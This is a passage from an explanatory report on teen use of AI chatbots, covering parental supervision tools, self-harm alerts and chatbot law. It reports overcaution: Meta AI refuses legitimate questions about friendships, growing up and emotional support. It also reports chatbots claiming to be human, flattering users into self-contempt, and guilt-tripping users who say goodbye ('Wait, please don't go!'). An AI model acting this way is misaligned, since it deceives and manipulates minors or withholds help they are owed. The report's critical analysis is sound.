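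Some designs drew on the user's relationship with a character. Three apps had levels that tracked how close the user was to a character, and reaching a new level could unlock more "intimacy". Replika showed the user's companion in the background of its subscription screens. It also kept a "diary" of what the character had supposedly done while the user was away, and some entries seemed to invite the user to share more about themselves.

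The counts are less precise than they look, because an app with more screens has more places for a pattern to appear and the annotators sometimes disagreed about when ordinary marketing becomes manipulation. The researchers also tested only a new user's experience in November 2025 and didn't measure how the designs affected anyone. The study does show that all five apps had such designs and that a new user could come across them without looking for them.

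None of the five is a chatbot inside a large social network. But social platforms already use notifications, streaks and rewards, and Meta has tested follow-up messages from characters to bring people back to its apps. A platform that combined those tools with a character a teen loves could put much more pressure on the teen than either would alone.

### Claims of being human, flattery and goodbyes

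In Common Sense's tests, Meta's characters claimed to have families and go to school. One told a tester that it had seen her in the hallway and called her pretty. Such a message is more dangerous than an ordinary fictional detail because a real classmate could have sent it, and on Instagram the characters appeared in the same inbox as real people.

Rauh and colleagues recorded 171 cases in which the companion apps presented a character as human-like, for example by giving it emotions or proposing a coffee date. The model generated 84 of them, 67 were part of the apps' interfaces, and the researchers couldn't tell where the other 20 came from. Retraining the model to describe itself honestly would therefore leave many of these cues in place. On Linky, notifications from characters looked so much like those from other users that it wasn't clear which came from a person.

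An AI label at the top of the chat helps only if the character doesn't contradict it. A platform could let a character have a fictional school and sister during a story, but require it to answer truthfully when a user sincerely asks whether it is real. The platform could also forbid claims that connect the fiction to the user's own life, such as that the character saw the user that morning.

Flattery is harder to define. A chatbot that tells a nervous boy his presentation sounds good may give him useful confidence, but one that agrees he is a worthless "beta" makes him feel worse while appearing to take his side. Common Sense found that Meta AI accepted such terms from testers who expressed self-doubt and suggested accounts with similar content. Training can encourage such agreement because people often prefer replies that support what they already think. Raters who see only one reply at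 a time may also miss harm that builds up over 20 replies.

Goodbyes are easier to test. When Rauh and colleagues told the apps that they planned to unsubscribe and delete them, most sent sad replies or asked the user to explain. Nomi's character wrote "Wait, please don't go!" and said that it would miss the user deeply. The researchers sent only one message like this to each app, so they couldn't measure how often this happens. A platform could send a hundred different farewells to each of its characters and block any reply that contains guilt, a plea or a reason to stay. But if a teen's goodbye suggests that she may be about to hurt herself, the chatbot should keep talking and offer help.

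### Refusing too much

Refusing every question about sex, health or feelings would prevent most of these failures, but it would also block reasonable questions. Meta AI refused some of these questions in 2025, even though it allowed much more harmful conversations. Common Sense found that it refused legitimate questions about friendships, growing up and emotional support, sometimes with little more than "Sorry, I can't help". It gave affirming answers about sexual orientation and gender identity in some conversations, but only when the topic didn't trigger a filter.

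Refusing to answer can also harm a young user. A girl who asks about a late period and gets an error message may conclude that her question was shameful. She may also ask a stranger or a worse chatbot instead, and the first platform would still record the refusal as a success.

A filter that reacts to particular words will block a girl who uses the correct term for a part of her body and miss an adult-style seduction written in polite language. Common Sense recommended replacing keyword filters with systems that take account of context. Such a system could consider who is speaking, what they are asking for and whether they are describing a problem or starting a role-play.

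| A teen's message | Too permissive | Too restrictive | A better reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| She asks how contraception works | Turns the explanation into a sexual scene | Refuses because the subject is sex | Explains it plainly and says where she can get confidential advice |
| He wonders whether he is gay | Flirts with him or tells him what he is | Refuses to discuss sexuality | Answers his questions and says there is no hurry to choose a label |
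| She is skipping meals because she hates her body | Suggests a diet | Ends the conversation | Responds with concern, gives no weight-loss advice and helps her think of an adult to tell |
| A teacher has asked her to keep their messages secret | Treats it as a romance | Blocks the message | Says it isn't her fault and directs her to a trusted adult or a child-protection service |

Meta's own changes show how hard the balance is. In 2025 it decided that its chatbots should refer teens to experts instead of discussing self-harm directly. But a teen who has just admitted to hurting herself may feel dismissed if the chatbot only gives her a phone number. By July 2026, after the clinicians' review, Meta was training the assistant to acknowledge a teen's feelings when it gave a helpline number, and not to end the conversation too abruptly.

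Companies usually publish what their chatbots refuse, if they publish anything. They should also test a set of questions that a good school nurse would answer, and report how often the teen version answers them properly. Otherwise a company can improve its safety figures by making the chatbot less useful to the teens who have nobody else to ask.

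## What can parents see and control?

If Ella's mother links her account to Ella's for supervision, she can see that Ella asked Meta AI about health this week, but not what Ella asked. Neither Meta nor Snap lets parents read a teen's conversations with its chatbot.

### What Meta shows parents

In October 2025, Meta promised its first parental controls for AI, which would let parents block individual AI characters or turn off one-to-one chats with all of them. These controls have no effect while teens' access to characters is paused.

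Meta introduced topic summaries for its assistant in April 2026. A supervising parent sees up to ten topics the teen asked about in the past seven days, and the teen sees the same list. Meta sorts messages into 16 categories. A request for an easy after-school snack counts as Lifestyle, and a question about comforting a friend whose siblings ignore him counts as Relationships.

Such broad categories protect the teen's privacy but make the list hard to interpret. Health and Well-being covers physical health, emotional health, healthcare, and substance use and recovery, and a question about any of these shows the parent all four. A father whose son asked about a sprained ankle may therefore see "substance use and recovery". According to Android Central's *Meta gives parents a way to see what their teens are asking*, subjects that Meta AI refuses to discuss, such as self-harm, still appear in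 the summary. But if self-harm appears as Health and Well-being, a parent can't distinguish it from a question about an ankle. The list may be empty for a teen who writes only a few words at a time, because Meta can't categorise very short messages.

On 5 October 2026 Meta extended supervision to its separate Meta AI app. Parents can see topics there too, and Hutchinson reports that they can switch on Limited Content, which makes the assistant decline more prompts. The extension is worldwide, according to MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026). Without it, a teen could have avoided the topic summaries by using the separate app.

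### Snapchat's switch, and what stays hidden

Snapchat's Family Center covers users aged 13 to 17, WSVN reported. It shows parents less about My AI than Meta's tools show about Meta AI, but it lets them turn the chatbot off. Snap says the switch blocks My AI "from responding to your teen", so the chatbot may still appear in the teen's chat list. Parents can also see how often a teen uses My AI, according to a sponsored article in Today's Parent.

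Family Center mostly gives parents information about people, such as who a teen's friends are and whom the teen has recently contacted. Snap says that since January 2026 parents have also been able to see how a new friend might know the teen and how much time the teen spends on chats, the camera, the map and videos.

| What a parent can do | Meta AI | Snapchat's My AI |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the assistant off | No switch announced | Yes |
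| Read the conversations | No | No |
| See topics | Up to ten from the past seven days | Not among Snap's listed tools |
| Get alerts about suicide or self-harm | Yes, where available | Not among Snap's listed tools |
| Make replies stricter | Yes, with Limited Content | Not among Snap's listed tools |

Parents who don't want their teen to use the AI assistant on Instagram can only limit it indirectly. Meta lets parents cap daily use of the app at as little as 15 minutes, and in 2025 it said the cap included time spent talking to its AIs. But the cap also cuts the time a teen has for everything else in the app.

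Neither company's description of its parental tools mentions a way to see or clear what a chatbot remembers about a teen. OpenAI says ChatGPT's parental controls do include switches for memory, voice and images, along with quiet hours. A supervising parent also won't see the replies a teen reads when a chatbot answers other people in a group chat. If Ella opens a second account that the platform doesn't connect to her, her mother's supervision doesn't cover it.

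### From a message to an alert

Since July 2026, Meta has alerted supervising parents when its software flags a teen's chat with Meta AI for a risk of suicide or self-harm and a human reviewer doesn't rule the risk out. Each alert includes expert advice on how to talk to the teen. Meta asked parents and experts which conversations should trigger an alert.

Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) gives no time limit for the review. Suppose Ella writes late one evening that everyone would be better off without her. If nobody reviews the chat until morning, her mother won't get an alert during the night, when she could have helped most.

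Meta has given more detail about how it delivers a related alert, which tells parents when a teen repeatedly searches for terms linked to suicide or self-harm. The parent gets an email, text or WhatsApp message as well as an in-app notification, according to Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026). Tapping the notification opens a full-screen explanation. These search alerts began on Instagram in early 2026 and reached supervising parents worldwide in August. Meta extended them to Facebook on 29 October, according to Bell's *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content* (2026).

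The chat alerts started in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and Meta promised them worldwide by the end of 2026. In Australia they cover only 16- and 17-year-olds, according to Capital Brief. iGeeksBlog's *Meta AI can now alert parents when teens discuss self-harm* lists the services the alerts cover as Instagram, Facebook and Meta Horizon, Meta's virtual reality service. If that list is complete, Ella could write the same message to Meta AI on WhatsApp and her mother would not get an alert.

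### How to reduce false alerts

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose one million teens use a chatbot and 1,000 of them are at risk. A detector with the error rates from the earlier example catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It produces 900 true alerts and 9,990 false ones, so only about 8% of its alerts are correct.

A company can reduce false alerts by having people review alerts or by raising the detector's threshold so that it flags only stronger signs. Suppose reviewers dismiss 90% of the false alerts but also 5% of the true ones. Suppose also that with a higher threshold, the detector catches only 70% of the teens at risk but wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

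| Invented system | True alerts | False alerts | Share correct | At-risk teens missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 900 | 9,990 | 8% | 100 |
| Detector and human review | 855 | 999 | 46% | 145 |
| Higher threshold | 700 | 999 | 41% | 300 |
| Higher threshold and human review | 665 | 100 | 87% | 335 |

Human review and a higher alert threshold remove about the same number of false alerts here, but the higher threshold misses twice as many teens at risk. Review costs more and exposes more private chats to strangers. Using both makes nearly every alert correct but misses a third of the teens at risk.

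Meta's reviewers probably dismiss fewer false alerts than those in the example, because Meta sends an alert whenever a teen's intent is ambiguous. If reviewers kept all 900 true alerts but dismissed only half of the false ones, about 15% of the alerts would be correct. That may still be the right choice, because a false alert might cause a frightening evening and an awkward talk, while a missed one could lead to a teen's death. But Meta warned that unnecessary search alerts could make the alerts less useful overall, and a parent who has had three false alarms may not hurry to open the fourth message.

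Meta could show whether it has struck a good balance by publishing how many chats the detector flags, how many of those reviewers dismiss, and how many alerts parents later judge justified.

### What parents and psychologists wanted

In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked parents and experts to judge real conversations between young people and AI companions. Eleven Character.AI users aged 13 to 21 donated 253 chat logs, and the researchers chose eight excerpts from them. After five pilot interviews, they interviewed eight parents and 13 people with a background in developmental psychology, all in the United States. Each participant read four excerpts, commented while reading, and then discussed where the limits should be and what a platform should do. Most interviews took two to three hours. Four of the experts completed only part of the study.

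The two groups agreed that sexually explicit conversations are wrong for any minor, and both worried that an adult character who romances a teen could make predatory behaviour seem normal. They thought a chatbot could help a teen who needs to vent, but could not replace therapy. Both wanted alerts to give parents context and advice instead of a raw transcript.

Parents and experts disagreed more about how to recognise danger. Parents tended to react to single events, and could rate a whole conversation high-risk because of one mention of suicide or one flirtatious line. The experts looked for patterns, such as repeated references to self-harm or growing dependence on the chatbot.

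Parents and experts differed in the same way over alerts. Many parents wanted to hear about sex, drugs, bullying and disturbing characters as well as emergencies. Experts mostly wanted to involve parents only in a crisis, and otherwise to offer the teen a helpline or a conversation with a professional. But they didn't all define a crisis the same way. One would respond to a passing mention of self-harm with a hotline and tell the parents only if it became a pattern, while another would report any mention of suicide, as a counsellor would.

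Meta's alerts combine the two approaches. Its search alerts require several searches within a short time, which roughly matches the experts' interest in patterns. A single ambiguous message can trigger a chat alert, as many parents would want, but chat alerts cover only suicide and self-harm, as most of the experts would prefer.

Some participants suggested a step between telling parents nothing and alerting them. After an intense conversation, a neutral "lobby" character could ask the teen how it felt and suggest talking to someone they trust. The teen would then decide what to share. This could work well for a quarrel or a break-up, but it would not be enough for a teen who has described a plan to kill herself.

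The sample was small and self-selected, and some of the experts were parents too. The excerpts may also have made patterns hard to see, although participants could open the full logs. The researchers recorded what adults wanted but didn't test whether any of it would help, and they didn't ask young people what they thought of the proposals.

### How many families use supervision?

Parents get alerts only if they have set up supervision. If one family in ten had done so (another invented figure), and at-risk teens were as likely to be supervised as other teens, only 100 of the 1,000 at-risk teens in the earlier example would have a supervising parent. The detector would flag about 90 of them. The parents of the other 910 would get no alert, in 900 cases because they hadn't set up supervision.

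Good figures on the share of teen accounts with parental controls turned on are hard to find. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified in August 2026 in the states' case against Meta that he couldn't recall whether the company had ever disclosed that percentage, according to The New Indian Express' *Instagram chief admits touting teen safety tool* (2026).

Mosseri's testimony about another optional tool shows why it matters which percentage a company reports. In December 2021, Meta announced that more than 90% of teens who set reminders to take a break kept them on. It didn't disclose that the tool had reached only 1% or 2% of accounts. If 2% of teens set the reminders and 90% of those kept them, fewer than one teen in 50 was still using them. Mosseri said that use had since improved significantly and that Instagram later turned the feature on by default for teens. NPR's *Instagram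 head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) reports that he wished the company had fixed it sooner.

The low uptake of break reminders suggests that platforms shouldn't rely on families to find and turn on an important safeguard, though it doesn't show how many parents use supervision, because the reminders are for teens. Fairplay similarly objected that Meta's topic summaries make parents responsible for safety instead of the platform. That objection is strongest where a parental tool replaces a safe default. Suicide alerts are different because a parent can do things a platform can't, such as locking away painkillers.

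### Does supervision change anything?

The most direct evidence from the 2026 trials is Project MYST, an internal Meta study that emerged in a Los Angeles case in February. Meta worked with the University of Chicago to survey 1,000 teens and their parents. According to The American Bazaar, the study found "no association" between parental supervision and how attentive teens were to their social media use or how well they could control it, whether parents or teens reported the supervision. Teens who had been through stressful events were less able to regulate their use.

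ProPakistani's *Research Shows Parental Control Does Not Help Social Media Addicted Kids* (2026) reports that time limits and restricted access had little effect, but a survey can't establish that. Parents may supervise more closely because a teen is already struggling, which could hide a real benefit. For instance, if supervision halves late-night scrolling but only the heaviest scrollers are supervised, they may end up scrolling about as much as unsupervised teens.

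The study also concerned compulsive social media use, not conversations with chatbots. A parent who can't stop her son scrolling might still get him to a doctor after an alert. Mosseri testified that he remembered nothing specific about the project beyond its name, although a document seemed to show that he had approved it. Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026), published the month before, had accused plaintiffs' lawyers of citing the company's internal documents selectively.

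Meta could get better evidence by inviting a randomly chosen group of families to set up supervision and comparing their teens with teens in families that got no special invitation. Every family could still use the tools, so nobody would lose protection. A month after an alert, researchers could ask parents and teens what happened next, including whether the teen got help and whether they stopped confiding in anyone.

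### Privacy and dangerous homes

A teen who knows that a parent may get an alert might write less honestly or move to a chatbot that sends none. One expert told Yu and colleagues that no young person would willingly use a platform that logged every conversation for their parents. The researchers also cite an earlier study in which 76% of children's reviews of parental control apps gave one star, though children who are content with an app may not bother to review it. The reviewers' complaints included damage to their relationships with their parents.

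Supporters reply that a teen's privacy has limits when her life is at risk. ConnectSafely's *Meta Expands AI Safety Features to Help Protect Teens at Risk* quotes the organisation's head, Larry Magid, who believes that teens have a right to privacy but urged Meta to adopt the alerts. Meta withholds the conversations from parents, and it told supervised teens about the search alerts before starting them.

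These replies are convincing for emergencies but less so for the weekly topics, which parents see whether or not anything is wrong. A boy's questions about whether he is gay would be partly hidden, because self-identity falls under Relationships along with friendships and families. But a girl's doubts about her parents' religion would probably appear as Spirituality, which could start an argument in a strict home.

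For some teens, the parent who receives the alert is the source of the danger. If a girl tells Meta AI that she wants to die because her stepfather hits her, and he supervises her account, an alert could warn him that she has begun to talk. Some experts in the study by Yu and colleagues raised a milder concern, that certain parents would overreact or lack the skills to help.

Teens can reject a parent's invitation to Snapchat's Family Center (Fortune, 2022), but a violent parent can force them to accept, and a refusal may itself make the parent suspicious. Human review offers better protection than the option to refuse, because the reviewer may see from the chat that the home is unsafe. Meta didn't say in its announcement of the alerts what reviewers should do in that case. They could withhold the alert and pass the case to a child-protection service, or to the police if the danger is immediate.

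Platforms could also let every supervised teen name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, who would receive alerts if a reviewer thought a parent shouldn't. Platforms would have to prevent the parent from seeing or changing that choice. If a teen has nobody to name, the chatbot could tell her that a parent may get an alert and offer a confidential helpline before she says more. Some teens would stop writing then, but they would at least know where they could speak safely.

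## What does the law require of chatbots that minors can use?

A company that puts an assistant into a social app has to follow several kinds of law, including chatbot statutes, children's privacy law and rules for online platforms. California imposes the most detailed duties. It has one chatbot statute in force, and a much stricter one takes effect in 2027.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What it covers |
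|---|---|---|
| Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), US | In force, with an amended rule | Data from children under 13 |
| SB 243, California | In force since 1 January 2026 | Companion chatbots |
| SB 1119 or "Adam's Law", California | Starts 1 January 2027, with most duties from 1 July | Companion chatbots |
| Digital Services Act, EU | In force | Online platforms |
| AI Act, EU | In force in stages | AI systems in general |
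| Online Safety Act, UK | In force | Services where users share content, search services and pornography |
| Age-restricted material codes, Australia | In force for social media and AI companions since March 2026 | Sexual, violent and self-harm material |

### Which chatbots count

SB 243 covers more than the apps people usually call companions. The statute, reproduced in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The definition depends on what the chatbot can do, regardless of what the company designed it for. In *Adam's Law*, an analysis for the law firm ZwillGen, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect the definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots.

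The statute has three exceptions. The first is for bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help. The second is for video game characters that talk only about the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sex. The third is for stand-alone voice speakers that don't sustain a relationship and don't tend to provoke emotional responses.

JCOTS reports a concern that the exceptions could let mainstream chatbots avoid the law's requirements. The word "only" in them should prevent much of that. For example, a platform that called its assistant a productivity tool would have to explain why Ella, the fictional 14-year-old, can also tell it about her quarrel with Noor.

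Britain's Online Safety Act covers only chatbots with certain features. Ofcom explained in November 2024 that a chatbot is covered if users can share its output or their own characters with each other, if it searches several websites or databases, or if it can generate pornography. A chatbot that has none of these features and only talks with one person at a time falls outside the Act. In February 2026 the government announced that it would close this gap by applying the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbot providers. Illegal content includes child sexual abuse material and encouragement of suicide, but those duties alone wouldn't stop a chatbot from telling a 14-year-old that it loves them.

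The EU's Digital Services Act applies to online platforms, which store what users provide and make it public. Instagram is one, but most stand-alone chatbots aren't. If minors can use a platform, Article 28 requires it to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 apply this duty to chatbots built into platforms. Platforms shouldn't switch AI features on automatically for minors or entice minors to use them. They should also warn minors that a chatbot isn't a person and can be wrong. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission uses them when it judges whether a platform complies with Article 28. A company would find it hard to defend pinning a chatbot above a 13-year-old's friends, as Snap did with My AI.

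The requirements in Australia's codes depend on what a chatbot can produce. If it can have sexual conversations or generate material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, the company must keep minors away from that content, which may require age checks. The codes apply to companion apps and companion features inside social media. A company that breaks them faces a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

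### The new state laws, and Congress

State legislators introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). JCOTS counted 16 that had become law by the end of July, before California passed Adam's Law. Ten of the 16 have provisions specifically for minors.

New York's law came first, in 2025. It requires operators of companion chatbots to make reasonable efforts to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts, and its transparency rules are similar to California's, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025). JCOTS lists Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Oregon and Washington among the states whose proposals followed SB 243. Most of these proposals would require regular reminders that the chatbot isn't human, crisis referrals and stricter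 protections for minors, and would have the attorney general enforce them. Many would also bar chatbots from posing as licensed medical professionals.

Congress has been slower. In June 2026, the House passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, which would require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human, give minors crisis resources and remind them to take a break after three hours. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) describes a competing Senate measure as a challenge to the bill. A Senate committee then advanced four of its own proposals on chatbots and addictive design, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, and several senators called the House package "toothless".

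A federal law could also weaken protection in some states. One House bill, the SAFE BOTs Act, would block states from regulating the matters it covers. Teens in California would lose little if the bill displaced SB 243's break reminder, because it requires a similar one after three hours, but they would lose much more if it displaced Adam's Law.

### Knowing a user's age

SB 243's special duties to minors apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor, which gives companies an incentive not to find out. Adam's Law removes that incentive by requiring operators, from 1 January 2027, either to determine each user's age or to give everyone the protections for minors. The enacted text defines a child as anyone under 18 (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026).

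Apps will mostly get evidence of a user's age from the phone. A separate California law requires operating systems to ask for the user's age when someone sets up an account on the device. The app then receives one of four age bands: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. Eichen and Leong explain that a developer who receives this signal is deemed to have actual knowledge of the user's age range.

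This would help with Ella's second account. She can tell the app that she is 19, but if her own phone reports an age band of 13 to 15, the company can't rely on her answer. The signal won't help if the phone is registered to an adult.

Someone who opens a chatbot in a web browser may send no age signal. Operators must then use the standard for determining age in California's 2024 social media law, for which the attorney general proposed regulations in May 2026. The draft would allow face-based estimates, ID checks and cryptographic proofs that reveal only whether someone is a minor, but a typed birthday would not be enough. Colorado's 2026 law also requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service, and its draft regulations allow largely the same methods.

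The European approach is more cautious about collecting data. Article 28 doesn't oblige a platform to process extra personal data to find out whether a user is a minor. But the Commission's guidelines recommend age checks where the risks to minors are high, such as on pornography sites.

### Disclosing that the chatbot is AI

SB 243 requires a chatbot to tell all users that it is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. Known minors must always get this notice, plus a reminder at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. A teen who chats for two hours each night would never get that reminder.

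Adam's Law requires operators to repeat notices periodically during long conversations, rather than at a fixed interval, and to use language suited to minors. It also requires reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion. This addresses the problem of a character contradicting the label at the top of the screen.

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI. The Act makes an exception where this is obvious, but a nine-year-old may not recognize an AI that an adult would.

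### Sexual and romantic conversations

SB 243's rule on sexual content is narrow. When operators know a user is a minor, they must take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. A chatbot could tell a 13-year-old that she is beautiful and that it dreams of kissing her without doing either. Many of the "romantic or sensual" conversations that Meta's internal policy once allowed could therefore comply with SB 243.

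From July 2027, Adam's Law requires operators that admit minors to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing or simulating romantic interest in a minor. They must also take reasonable measures to stop it from claiming a special understanding of the user, encouraging the user to rely on it for emotional support, discouraging breaks, flattering the user out of proportion to the context, or asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going. Companion apps have tried various forms of this last tactic.

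The law also allows a chatbot to give age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect, bullying and other unsafe situations. The chatbot must not try to diagnose or treat a minor's health problems unless it is a regulated medical device. That should not stop it from explaining how contraception works, but a cautious company may block such questions anyway, because the law penalizes harmful answers but not needless refusals.

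Other countries' rules restrict romance less. Britain's Online Safety Act requires strong age checks for pornography, and Australia's codes cover sexually explicit material, but a chatbot's declaration of love may be neither pornographic nor sexually explicit. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that exploit a person's age to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. A character that used a 14-year-old's affection to keep her from leaving might break that ban, but a regulator would have to show both the distortion and the likely harm.

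### A six-month gap in California

Adam's Law deletes SB 243's three special duties to minors: the unconditional AI notice, the three-hour reminder and the measures against sexual content. The law sets no later date for the deletion, so it should take effect with the rest of the law on 1 January 2027, but the section that replaces those duties starts on 1 July.

For six months, California's chatbot statutes will require companies to determine users' ages but impose few special duties once a company has identified a minor. SB 243's general rules stay in force, including its crisis protocol and its warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. Laws against child sexual abuse material still apply. The gap looks like a drafting mistake, and companies could avoid harm from it by keeping their current protections until July.

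### Responding to suicide risk

SB 243 allows an operator to run a companion chatbot only if the operator has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish details of the protocol online. These requirements cover users of every age, so they would protect Ella even if the platform mistook her for an adult.

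When a minor poses a "credible and imminent threat" to herself, Adam's Law also requires operators to either notify a linked parent or give the minor a direct way to reach 988, the American crisis line, or an equivalent. A company can therefore comply without alerting parents before an act of self-harm. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that operators will have to alert parents, but the enacted text makes this optional.

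An operator that chooses to alert a parent must also tell the minor, and must not send the alert if doing so could seriously harm the minor. This exception would help a girl whose stepfather hits her, if the operator recognises the danger from her messages.

Once the operator knows that a minor has died or seriously harmed herself because of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent if practicable. This clause doesn't repeat the exception for dangerous homes. The operator must also keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. A grieving family could need those records in court, but a teen who recovers can't have the operator erase them during that time.

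### Assessing risk before launch

From July 2027, an operator that admits minors in California must assess the risks of a new or substantially changed chatbot before releasing it. The assessment must cover physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination. If the operator tested the chatbot only with public benchmarks, it must explain why it ran no tests of its own. The operator must also take reasonable measures against the risks it finds.

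The explanation about benchmarks could be useful because public tests mostly send a model a fixed set of messages, which can miss what happens when a character has talked with a lonely teen for a month. However, the law doesn't define how much remaining risk is too much, so a company could document a serious danger, adopt a modest measure against it and argue that the measure was reasonable.

Europe already has similar duties for platforms. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess their risks every year and before adding a feature likely to have a critical impact. X filed its yearly assessments without mentioning Grok. Britain's Online Safety Act requires a new assessment before a significant change to a service.

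### Data, memory and COPPA

COPPA, the main federal privacy law for children, protects only those under 13. It applies to online services directed to children and to other services with actual knowledge that they are collecting a child's personal information. These services must tell parents what information they collect and get their verifiable consent before collecting it. Parents can also see the data and have it deleted.

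Most social platforms set their minimum age at 13 and rely on the second condition. If an eight-year-old types her age to an assistant, as a Utah tester did with My AI, a regulator could argue that the company has actual knowledge. The company might answer that no employee read the message. Adam's Law avoids this argument in California by requiring companies to determine users' ages from the start.

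The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) amended the COPPA rule in 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of it. Companies now need separate parental consent before they disclose a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC explained that disclosing data to train AI is not integral. If a social platform gave a child's conversations to its model supplier for training, the parent's consent to the chatbot wouldn't be enough. The amended rule also forbids keeping children's data indefinitely and extends protection to biometric identifiers such as voiceprints.

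Ella is 14, so COPPA gives her nothing. Adam's Law gives her several protections that only a parent can loosen:

- The chatbot doesn't carry earlier conversations into new ones.
- It sends no push notifications.
- Each session lasts at most an hour.
- She can spend at most two hours a day with all the operator's companion chatbots together.

These settings stay fixed if no parent has linked an account to the minor's. That is much stricter than the 2026 Meta settlement, which exempts messaging from its two-hour limit and so may exempt chats with Meta AI.

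The memory rule has an exception for information needed to keep a minor safe, which would probably allow the temporary safety marker for a teen who has mentioned suicide. The rule is looser for 16- and 17-year-olds, who may return to stored conversations as long as the company doesn't use them to build a lasting profile. The text also appears to allow memory by default at those ages if the operator has effective controls, such as ones that prevent the chatbot from reviving dangerous topics. But an earlier provision requires operators to disable memory by default for all minors, so companies and courts may interpret the two provisions differently.

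Operators may not sell what they learn from a minor's chats or use it to target ads. They may show an ad related to what the minor asks about in the current session, so a minor who asks about hiking boots could still see an ad for boots. Operators may otherwise use the information only as necessary to provide a service the minor requested, protect safety or comply with the law.

That limit could stop Meta from using a Californian teen's chats with the assistant to choose the posts in her feed. Meta could argue that the feed is a service she requested, but a feed can work without her chats, so they don't seem necessary to provide it.

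In the EU, platforms may not show ads based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are minors. This rule doesn't cover how platforms choose which ordinary posts to show them.

### Reports, audits and penalties

From July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must state how many crisis referrals their chatbots made and describe their protocols, and the office must publish data from the reports. The number of referrals will be difficult to interpret. A rise from 10,000 to 20,000 could mean that more users were in distress, that detection improved or that the chatbot began sending helpline numbers to users who were not in crisis. The figure would be much more useful if operators also reported the number of users and a sample of missed cases.

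Adam's Law also requires independent audits. For chatbots already available, the first is due by 1 January 2029, but companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. Many small companion apps will therefore be exempt for years, although their characters may be riskier than a large platform's assistant. The law requires operators to publish only a high-level summary (CalMatters, 2026). The attorney general gets a fuller summary and can request the whole report for cause, but must keep it confidential.

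Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected minor for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A hypothetical platform that negligently left notifications on for 10,000 minors could face a penalty of up to $50 million. Minors and their parents can sue for actual harm, but only over some of the duties, including the crisis protocol, default settings and banned behaviour, which includes some unlawful advertising during chats. They can't sue under this law over the sale of a minor's data. For emotional harm, they have to show serious distress.

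The FTC has gathered information about chatbots without imposing new duties on companies to change them. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they evaluate chatbots that act as companions, limit harm to minors and inform parents about risks. JCOTS's August 2026 account of the inquiry mentions no findings. The companies' answers could still be valuable because they may include unpublished test results.

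### Is a chatbot's reply protected speech?

The First Amendment limits the US government's power to restrict or compel speech. Whether a chatbot's output counts as speech is unsettled. JCOTS notes that users may have a right to receive that output even if the software has no rights of its own.

In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway in Florida let most of the lawsuit that Sewell Setzer III's mother had brought against Character.AI continue. She wrote that she wasn't prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

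Most recent disputes concern social media. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, sued New York on 13 November 2026 over a law that requires mental health warnings on social platforms. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) describes the law as forcing websites to act as the state's mouthpieces. *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* (Law360) reports that a court has already blocked a similar measure in Colorado. NetChoice has also challenged New York's SAFE for Kids Act (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*).

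States have also won in court. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Ohio on its law restricting minors' use of social media. In *netchoice*, a collection of posts on the blog Techdirt, Masnick and Gellis criticise the court for relying on selected horror stories and ignoring evidence of a more complicated picture. Even if they are right about the evidence, other states can cite the ruling as precedent.

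These cases suggest that some parts of California's law are more likely to survive a court challenge than others. The notice that a user is talking to an AI states a plain fact, and American courts give states more freedom to require factual notices than contested opinions. The ban on disproportionate flattery is more vulnerable, because it depends on what the chatbot writes and a company can't easily tell where encouragement ends and flattery begins. Limits on notifications and memory are easier to defend as rules about a product's design. If a court struck down the flattery rule, the others could remain in force, because the legislature made the provisions severable.

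### Whose words are they under Section 230?

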